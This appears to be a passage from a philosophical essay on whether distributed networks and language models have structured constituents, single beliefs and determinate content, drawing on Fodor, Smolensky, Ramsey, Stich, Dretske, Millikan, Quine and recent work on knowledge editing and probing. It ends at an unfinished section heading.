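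The tables for John and Mary show how this is possible. Exchanging the two columns of the first table produces the second, so one fixed operation on four numbers turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same operation works for any pair of names, and at no point does it need to identify either of them. (With the overlapping roles, a different fixed operation does the same job.)

Swapping columns or changing a sentence from active to passive is still far simpler than human reasoning. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models, including Pollack's, Smolensky's and Chalmers's, that supposedly met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether they did. Aydede also declined to say that they had, but he thought the models had at least made it an open question whether a process can respond to structure that isn't explicitly there.

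### Can a recoverable part cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that a mental process can respond only to states that actually occur. The network can produce the table for "John loves Mary" without producing the vector for John, so that vector cannot cause the next step, even though someone could calculate it from the table. Aydede reports their charge that Smolensky had confused representing constituent structure, as a drawing of a brick wall does, with having it, as the wall itself does.

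They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The first table above is the sum of John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient. But it is also the sum of two quite different products:

$$(0.6,0.8)\otimes(0.6,0.8)+(-0.8,0.6)\otimes(-0.8,0.6)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The four numbers alone don't determine which of these is the real decomposition. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that written sentences have the same problem. One can cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The words are the real parts because the system reading the sentence is set up to respond to spaces, and a network can likewise be set up to respond to certain vectors and not others. This seems right, and it implies that we can't identify a network's constituents from its activations alone. We also have to look at what the rest of the network does with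 those activations.

Fodor and McLaughlin still objected that Smolensky could build a systematic network but connectionism didn't require him to. He could also build a network that can represent *aRb* only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini agrees that this is true of connectionism in general, but not of tensor products. A network that has vectors for John, Mary and the roles, and that can multiply and add them, can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Classicists also have to assume a suitable grammar.

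Smolensky answers the causal objection by separating two levels of description. The lower level describes the units and connections, which cause the network to move from one state to the next, and it specifies those steps exactly. The higher level describes constituents such as John-as-agent, and explains why the network behaves systematically without giving the exact steps. Guarini uses this distinction to deny that such a network implements a classical system, on the grounds that one level implements a higher one only if the higher-level description is a complete and precise account of how the system changes. A Fortran program meets this condition, but a symbolic description of the network does not.

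Smolensky defended a version of this view at length in the 1990s, but McLaughlin and Fodor continued to oppose it. McLaughlin (1997) offered a partial reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described the proposal as using vectors to encode classical trees, and argued that Smolensky's solution "still doesn't work".

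The strength of the causal objection depends on how later units process the table. Suppose each one computes a weighted sum of the numbers in it. Processing the whole table then gives the same result as processing John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient separately and adding the results. The John component makes its own contribution to everything downstream, and if we replace it with Bill ⊗ agent, the output changes by the difference between the two contributions. That seems to be enough to make the component a cause. But most reasonably powerful networks are nonlinear, so the contributions of different components interact, and the claim that each has its own effects is only approximately true.

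The worked example also casts doubt on Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that a constituent occur whenever the whole does. The table seems to meet this requirement with the original role vectors, because its left column contains a copy of John, but not with patient = (0.6, 0.8). Smolensky points out that if the processing is linear, networks with local and distributed codes behave identically, apart from a few exceptions such as how they respond to damage. A difference that disappears when we change coordinates is unlikely to be what makes thought systematic. The requirement might matter more in nonlinear networks, but that has to be shown. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin's only argument for it was to ask how else a process could respond to structure.

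### What an experimenter should expect to find

Suppose we train a network until it handles "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" equally well. Fodor and his co-authors would expect the network to represent John with the same symbol in both cases, as a separate part, and later steps to operate on that symbol whatever else is present. A description in terms of symbols and rules should then predict the network's behaviour exactly, except where it runs out of memory or breaks down. If there are no such parts, they would expect the systematicity to be accidental, so that a different training set could easily have produced a network that understands one sentence but not its reverse.

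On Smolensky's account, the patterns for John as agent and John as patient should overlap but not be identical, and a simple linear operation should recover the name from either. The network should make more mistakes when roles have similar vectors or when one state holds many bindings, and these should tend to be swaps, such as putting Mary in John's role. Rules stated in words should work well in ordinary cases and fail on contradictory or unusual ones. Van Gelder's position is compatible with this but predicts less, because the procedure that recovers the parts could be complicated and the network might never carry it out.

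Swapping the agent and patient components inside a single vector would help to decide between these views. If the network then treats Mary as the lover, and the same swap works for other names, then components without units of their own can have the effects that Fodor and McLaughlin reserved for separate symbols.

McCoy (2025) presents the hypothesis that ordinary trained networks have tensor product structure even though nobody designed it into them. Researchers can test this directly by training filler and role vectors so that their summed products match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. A close fit supports the hypothesis, and the support is stronger if the network still works when the fitted vectors replace the originals.

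Transformers make the dispute harder to settle, because they keep a separate vector for every token. After "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the vectors at "Greg" and "Laura" are still available to later positions, so a classicist could say that the two names occur as separate parts. But if the vector at the last full stop represents both people and both jobs, it must do so in a single list of numbers, without separate parts. Something like the binding vectors that researchers have since found in language models would then have to link Greg to "nurse" and Laura to "physicist".

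## Whether a distributed network holds single beliefs: the argument of 1990 and its tests

Smolensky expected everyday concepts to describe a network's states only roughly. The philosopher Stephen Stich, commenting on Smolensky's theory in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, thought its consequences might be much more radical. He wrote that if such networks could model a broad range of thought, folk psychology would be in trouble. Folk psychology is the set of everyday concepts and principles, such as belief and desire, that people use to predict and explain one another's behaviour.

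In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) turned this into a detailed argument that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. Beliefs would be like phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once thought explained burning. They took no position on whether the networks were the right model. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument, since anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can use it to reject the networks.

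### What common sense is supposed to claim

The argument depends on a premise about what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Ramsey and colleagues hold that common sense commits people to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have contents, and help cause other beliefs and desires and, ultimately, behaviour.

A functionally discrete belief is one that a person can gain or lose on its own. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs to know about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief, but he can gain or lose it while that knowledge stays the same. The content of a belief matters because people ordinarily generalise about those who share it. They assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that psychology could study.

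The causal part of the claim is easiest to see in a case with two possible causes. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he reached that conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and one of the beliefs may have played no part in it.

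Many older models of memory have all these properties. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting one node removes one proposition, and a search through the network may activate some propositions and never reach others.

### Two networks and seventeen propositions

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They coded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained Network A on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have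 scales", neither of which was in its training set.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this network has 68 weights and 5 biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). These 73 numbers store the truth values of sixteen propositions, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that no part of them stores the fact that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers. They say that when the network classifies "dogs have fur" as true, it makes no sense to ask whether its record of some other proposition contributed.

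Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way as Network A, but with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would have gained a node, but Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Countless other networks could also store the fact that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues claim that these networks would have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe.

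The comparison between A and B proves less than it seems to, because networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different weights throughout, even when they learn the same propositions. A more informative test would be whether some change to Network A could add "Fish have eggs" without altering the other sixteen answers.

Ramsey and colleagues partly anticipated this. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understands the system can still erase only that sentence. They conceded that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

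### Regions of activation space

Such a code might be in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. The belief might be that point, or a region around it. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark discusses the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a network that represents a mouse eating sesame seeds. If a distinct region of the network's activation space represents this, Clark asks, in what sense does the network lack an inner item that corresponds to the belief?

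Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. The critics could say instead that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions would not be separate causes, because the same weights underlie all of them. Nothing would then make it true that Clouseau used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel.

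This is a good objection to identifying standing beliefs with activation patterns, but it doesn't apply to currently active thoughts. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no reason why one account should cover both. Learning history and connection strengths might explain standing beliefs, while patterns over the hidden units explain active ones. Classical theories have a similar division, since they can't store a separate symbol for everything a person believes. Chalmers's distinction between weights and activations parallels Egan's.

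Networks with the same belief might also have regions of activation space in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task. Two networks can therefore organise their inputs in much the same way even though their weights look unrelated.

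Clark himself doubted that regions in single networks would match everyday contents. He expected many networks to handle unfamiliar fragments of each task, and cited the oddly specific deficits that follow some brain injuries as partial evidence. Experimenters can check whether language models have regions or directions for familiar contents.

### Spread out but separable

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied with a model that Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey objected that none of the model's features were truly both distributed and causally discrete. He was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel that the 1990 paper was wrong about what networks with the same belief have in common.

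"Distributed" can mean two things. A network might spread each fact over many weights but give every fact its own set of weights. Or it might use the same weights for many facts, which is called superposed storage. In an article listed by PhilArchive, the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that any problem there may be with explaining a network's behaviour by selected stored facts comes from superposed storage, not from distribution.

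But even superposed facts can be separable. The tensor products of the 1990s provide a simple example. Give two landmarks and two cities these vectors:

$$\text{Needle}=(1,1),\quad \text{Eiffel}=(1,-1),\quad \text{Seattle}=(3,1),\quad \text{Paris}=(1,3)$$

We can store both locations in one table of four weights:

$$M=\tfrac12\,(\text{Seattle}\otimes\text{Needle}+\text{Paris}\otimes\text{Eiffel})=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

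Multiplying the table by the vector for the Space Needle gives (3, 1), which is Seattle, and multiplying it by the vector for the Eiffel Tower gives (1, 3), which is Paris. Both facts contribute to all four weights. Now let Rome be (5, 1), and move the Eiffel Tower there by adding half of (Rome − Paris) ⊗ Eiffel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

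Every weight has changed. The new table still maps the Space Needle to Seattle, but it now maps the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Someone who compared the two tables number by number, as Ramsey and colleagues compared their networks, would see only widespread differences.

We can also use the table to address the question about Clouseau. When we look up the Space Needle, the stored fact about the Eiffel Tower contributes nothing, because the vectors for the two landmarks are at right angles. If they weren't, the second fact would change the answer by an amount we could calculate. So in a linear memory like this one, it makes sense to ask whether a superposed fact played a role. Network A is nonlinear and much less orderly, so the example shows only that superposition doesn't rule out discreteness.

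It is also a better test than Clark's proposal elsewhere to ask whether the person would have acted differently without the belief. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when another cause could have produced the same result. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly count the belief about the train as having played no part. Settling such cases requires looking at the steps that actually led to the conclusion.

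### Beliefs without matching parts

Egan's main objection does not depend on anyone finding a hidden code. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This follows only if a cause must be a discrete part at the lower level of description, which sciences don't usually require. The gene for sickle cell anaemia plays a distinct role in genetics, although the complex of chemicals that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also points out that beliefs rarely come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, similarly thinks that ordinary beliefs are moderately holistic, though still discrete to some degree.

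Egan shows that the argument is invalid as it stands. But she doesn't show how a pattern spread across a network acts as a single cause, which is what we would want to know about any particular network.

Clark later gave a more radical response, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretivism, which holds that anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. On this view, no discovery about discrete vehicles could show that something lacks beliefs. According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark then had to deny that common sense treats beliefs as straightforward causes, and had to find some way to exclude a robot that runs on an enormous look-up table. Clark excluded it by requiring that a believer be able to judge that it had misapplied a concept, and that it have conscious experiences.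 Stich replied that his cat could probably not meet the first requirement, but that his family would still insist that it had beliefs.

Stich had meanwhile come to doubt that "there are no beliefs" follows from "folk psychology is false". People can be badly wrong about something that exists, as astronomers before Copernicus were about the planets. He came to suspect that there is often no determinate answer to whether a mistaken theory was about something real. If so, the claim that beliefs do not exist may be neither true nor false. The narrower question of whether a trained network stores facts that one can change separately does have an answer.

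### Editing one fact in a language model

An early complaint about Network A was that it would need retraining to learn a new fact, whereas people can learn one fact at a time, as Henry does when we tell him where the keys are. Language models can also do this within a single text. After reading "Greg is a nurse", they can use that fact at once without any change to their weights. But standing beliefs are more like the facts stored in the weights, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

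In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find and change such facts. Chalmers lists this among existing work on interpreting AI systems in terms of propositions. To find the facts, Meng's team used a method called causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded activation each time, to measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. On average over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring only the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of them.

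Tracing acts on activations, so it shows where a fact is in use. Meng and colleagues inferred that the MLPs in the middle layers look the fact up, and they tested this by editing the weights of one of them. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory like the table above:

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$k_*$ is the vector for the subject, $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model produce the new answer, and *C* records how the vectors for other subjects overlap. For the two landmarks above, the formula gives exactly the change that switched the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. In GPT-2 XL, edits using the formula made the new answer more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model gave the right answer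 the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

That looks a lot like the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would hurt their case. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing did not show where to edit. Working mainly with the model GPT-J, they could often overwrite a fact at layers where tracing gave no sign of it. Once they knew which layer had been edited, the tracing result for that fact barely improved their predictions of whether the edit would work, explaining only about 3% more of the variation in the most favourable variant of the task. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may add something that overrides the fact without erasing it.

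A new belief should also affect other answers. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested this on 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For example, if a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models could evidently infer many of the consequences when the fact was in their activations, so the edits failed because of how they stored it.

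Edited models also handled rewordings less well than early scores suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that methods with published success rates of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic question answering. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) developed *PropMEND*, which trains a second network to adjust the weight updates so that the edited model also picks up the consequences of the new fact. The method nearly doubled accuracy on questions that required reasoning from that fact, but its advantage shrank on unfamiliar subjects and relations.

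The most belief-like results come from a less targeted method, training a model on many generated documents that take a false fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and targeted weight edits. They tested whether a model used the fact in distant inferences, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether probes found that its activations resembled those for facts it had learned normally. Prompting and targeted weight edits did poorly. Models trained on the documents often passed all three tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

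Researchers can give a language model a single new belief, or something that behaves much like one, which counts against the claim that distributed storage makes single beliefs impossible. But the most effective method trains the model on many texts about the fact and its context, while editing a single association often does little more than change the model's answer to a question. This fits Corbí's moderately holistic picture of belief better than it fits a semantic network, in which one can add a node without changing anything else.

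## What gives a state its content, and whether words can match it

When researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they assume that some of its internal states are about the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers disagree about what would make that true. Some say a state gets its content from the information it carries, others from what selection or learning shaped it to do, and others from the interpretation that makes best sense of the whole system. These accounts can assign different contents to the same state, so which sentence expresses its content may depend on which account is right.

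### Information and error

Smoke carries information about fire. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske analysed this relation and tried to build a theory of content on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state R indicates a condition C, in Dretske's sense, if and only if, given certain background conditions,

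$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the same sound would no longer indicate a visitor. So nobody can find out what a state indicates by examining the state alone.

To apply this to an activation, an investigator would record which inputs produce it and work out what they have in common. Chalmers points out that researchers already do much the same when they decide that a unit represents cats because it typically fires in response to cats. Dretske's condition is stricter, because a unit that sometimes fires without a cat would not indicate cats at all.

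A state that indicates something, in this strict sense, can't be wrong about it. Simpler causal theories have trouble with error too. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a state represents whatever causes it, its content is "cat or crumpled paper", and the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises when nobody is mistaken. Talk about a dog can remind someone of a childhood cat, but the resulting thought isn't about dogs.

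Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates the fuel level, but it still has that function, so its reading is wrong when the tank isn't full.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers who appeal to functions usually explain them by selection. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what helped ancestral animals survive. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory focuses on the part of a system that uses a representation, the "consumer". On this theory, the representation's content is whatever had to be true of the world for it to help its consumer do its job in the past.

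A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that crosses its field of view. The consumer of the frog's visual state is the system that catches prey, which benefited ancestral frogs only when it caught something nutritious. Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Evolution could select that system for responding to small, dark, moving things, but not for responding to nutrients, which a frog's eyes can't detect. On Neander's view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, though people might ordinarily say it represents a fly.

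What the frog's state represents determines when the frog is wrong. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter rolls past, it has made a mistake if its state represents a fly or food, but not if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing.

Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was just as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, so it can distinguish properties that always occur together, as it distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping. This rules out mere by-products. But in the frog's case both properties played a causal role, since the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and detecting them was useful because they were food.

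Paul Pietroski invented some animals, the kimu, to make Millikan's answer look implausible. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red things and climb a hill every morning to see one. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, red, but applies only to perception. It would not work for the concept of tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause our thoughts about it.

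In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts do not solve the problem and offers a new functional theory. Egan is more pessimistic, saying in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that neither informational nor functional theories pick out contents as specific as those we usually ascribe. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* reports her related argument that a scientist who says a brain state represents a face could equally have said it represents "two dots above a curved line", because that pattern varies with the state just as closely.

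If Egan is right, English may be too precise to express such a state exactly. "Fly" and "food" differ in meaning, but nothing in the frog determines which of them its state represents. A vaguer phrase might do better, but only if it left open the same distinctions that the state does.

New thoughts cause a different problem for functional theories. David Papineau, who holds one such theory, starts with whole beliefs and desires and asks what selection favoured each one for. But probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing carrots for horns, so selection cannot have favoured that desire for anything. Much of the text a language model processes is just as new. A functional theory of its states would probably have to give contents to reusable parts and explain how they combine, which reopens the dispute about constituents.

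Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains representation in terms of information and function. On Harding's summary (*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*), a component represents a property if it carries information about that property and the information helps explain how the system performs a task. Selection or learning must also have stabilised the system's performance of that task. To find an activation's content, we would then look for information that the model learned to compute because it improved its predictions, and that helps explain why those predictions succeed.

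### Interpretation and rival translations

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett approached content by asking how an interpreter could work out what someone thinks. In 1974 Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and must infer from this what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers explains that Lewis allowed the interpreter to use facts about what happens inside Karl as well as facts about his behaviour, whereas Davidson had allowed only facts about behaviour, and Dennett later took an approach similar to Davidson's. Davidson added a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should prefer interpretations that make most of the person's beliefs true.

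Lewis also suggested recording each result as a proposition that Karl believes or desires to some degree at some time, expressed by a sentence in our language or Karl's. This format assumes that some sentence fits each of Karl's beliefs, but there may be no sentence that fits a given activation.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which ties it to desire. Roughly, people believe that P if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Someone who opens a fridge may want food and believe there is some inside, or may want to cool down and believe the fridge is cold. Their further behaviour would usually show which.

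On this approach, a single activation has no content by itself. An interpreter would look at how the activation affects what the model goes on to do, and would accept "Greg is a nurse" as its content only as part of an interpretation that made sense of the model's behaviour as a whole.

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives the best-known reason to doubt that there is only one such interpretation. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A linguist would probably translate this as "There's a rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at the rabbit also points at some of its parts. To decide between the two translations, the linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But that requires translating the local word for "same", and a rival who prefers "rabbit part" can translate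 that word as "belongs with". Quine held that two complete translation manuals could conflict even if both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right.

"There's a rabbit" and "There are undetached rabbit parts" are true in the same circumstances, so if one gives the speaker's truth conditions exactly, so does the other. But they imply different things about what the parts of the speaker's sentence stand for, which matters if we want to know whether a state is structured like a sentence. Quine also thought that rival translation manuals could translate whole theoretical sentences in ways that were not even roughly equivalent, which would cast doubt on whether any translation of those sentences is exact. A similar problem may arise when two verbalisers, which are models that describe activations in words, score equally well but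 give different descriptions.

### Position in a space of states

Paul Churchland proposed that what an activation pattern represents depends on its position among the network's other possible patterns. On this view, patterns that are close together represent similar things, so an investigator would measure the distances between activations.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains sameness of content only within one space. If two networks have different numbers of units, or different connections, their spaces have different dimensions. To say that both networks have the concept of red, we would first have to say when a dimension in one means the same as a dimension in the other, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

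Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare distances without comparing dimensions. Suppose that one network has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 4) and yellow as (6, 8). Another network has one hidden unit and represents them as 0, 1 and 2. The distances from red to orange, orange to yellow and red to yellow are

$$(5,\,5,\,10)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,\,1,\,2)$$

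These two lists correlate perfectly, although the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort light readings from 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the readings in three ways, and used a fourth code that only numbered the samples in order. They trained five networks on each code, each starting from different random weights. Among networks that used the same code, the distances between hidden patterns all correlated at more than 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 between networks that used different codes for the light readings, and somewhat lower between those networks and the ones that received only sample numbers. In a second experiment, networks with different numbers of hidden units also developed similar representations.

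This answers the objection that nobody could compare two such spaces. It's weaker evidence that networks arrive at the same contents independently, because all of these networks learned the same five labels. Two of the codes for the light readings were also almost perfectly correlated before any training. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues later warned that similar comparisons can mislead researchers about whether two systems work the same way.

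Distances also don't determine which point stands for which color. If the second network represented red as 2 and yellow as 0, the distances would be the same. We know which point stands for red only because Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the sample that produced it. Position therefore determines what a state is about only when combined with something like Dretske's information.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that similarity of content would be of little use. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. Similarity also doesn't carry over from parts to wholes, as sameness does. These are good reasons to deny that nearby activations have the same truth conditions. But the activations might still share a gist, which would be enough for many purposes in interpreting a network.

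### When words are too coarse

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), argued that perception has content that does not depend on the perceiver's concepts, which philosophers now call nonconceptual content. He argued this partly because people can tell apart far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Someone may see that two red paint samples differ without having a concept of either shade. Evans also held that anyone who can think that Greg is a nurse, and who has the concept of a physicist, must be able to think that Greg is a physicist. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, but Evans treated it as a requirement on thought that perception did not have to meet.

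John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a perceiver can acquire a concept of a shade on the spot and express it by saying "that shade" while looking at the sample. He required that the perceiver be able to keep the shade in mind at least briefly afterwards. Sean Kelly objected that people can often distinguish two shades side by side but can't recognise either later, and so seem to lack this ability.

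Even if McDowell is right about perceivers, a reader who can't see the sample can't learn from "that shade" which shade is meant. Similarly, a reader can't learn from "Things are as this vector represents them" what the vector represents.

Evans's argument is also limited because it concerns the perceiver's own concepts, and somebody else may have a better vocabulary. Web designers specify colours with three whole numbers from 0 to 255, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. A sentence containing such a code can pick out a shade that English has no word for, and a reader can display it on a screen. So the fineness of a state doesn't by itself show that no sentence could express it. But we would need to know what the fine differences represent before we could invent a notation for them.

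Maps are hard to put into words for a related reason. A scale plan that shows Greg on a ward also shows how far the ward is from the lift, but a sentence can mention the ward without giving the distance. A short sentence therefore usually gives only part of what a map shows, which is why Camp needed an enormously long one to capture all of it.

In *The Measure of Mind* (2007), Robert Matthews compared describing mental states to measuring weights. We use the number 5 to say how much a parcel weighs without concluding that the parcel contains a 5. According to Matthews, we use sentences to pick out beliefs in much the same way. "Greg is a nurse" identifies a belief by its place in a system of sentences, and the belief need not have one part for Greg and another for being a nurse.

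Numbers can record weights because relations among numbers match relations among weights. Two 5-kilogram parcels balance one that weighs 10 kilograms, just as 5 + 5 = 10. We can also use pounds and say that each 5-kilogram parcel weighs about 11 pounds. Davidson made a similar point about Quine's rival translations, comparing them to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same facts with different numbers.

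The analogy suggests that how exactly a sentence can describe a state depends on how finely the scale is marked. A scale marked only in whole kilograms does not distinguish 5.1 kg from 5.2 kg. If a model represents something along a continuous range, as some curved features in language models appear to do, ordinary words may give a rounded reading, and a more exact one may need numerals. But the analogy doesn't guarantee that sentences are a good scale. We can use a balance to check that weights add up as numbers do, but someone still has to show which relations among mental states match relations among sentences, such as one sentence implying another.

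### Harding's tests for representation

Harding turns several of these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as criteria that several theories could adopt, rather than as a complete theory.

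The information test uses a probe and does not require Dretske's perfect correlation. If Z is the property and h is the activation, the information that they share is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where H(Z) measures our uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that half of a set of texts describe nurses and half physicists, so that we start with one bit of uncertainty. If a probe's average error on new texts is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about who is a nurse.

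To test whether a model uses some information, an experimenter removes it from the activation, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was", the experimenter has probably disturbed something else.

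If one property always accompanies another, it may be impossible to change information about one without changing information about the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. This is much like the frog's case, except that experimenters can construct texts in which one property occurs without the other.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would alter the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping other properties fixed. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

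*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed reliably at a particular task. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter condition on use, requiring a system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about and not merely to its position in a space of statistical patterns. It is hard to see which experiment would distinguish the two kinds of sensitivity, since every operation in a network acts on numbers.

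Harding's test also depends on which task we choose. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects to accounts based only on shared information, because a state should be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to judge it. A model that continues a false text with more falsehoods may be predicting the next token very well.

### The text or the world

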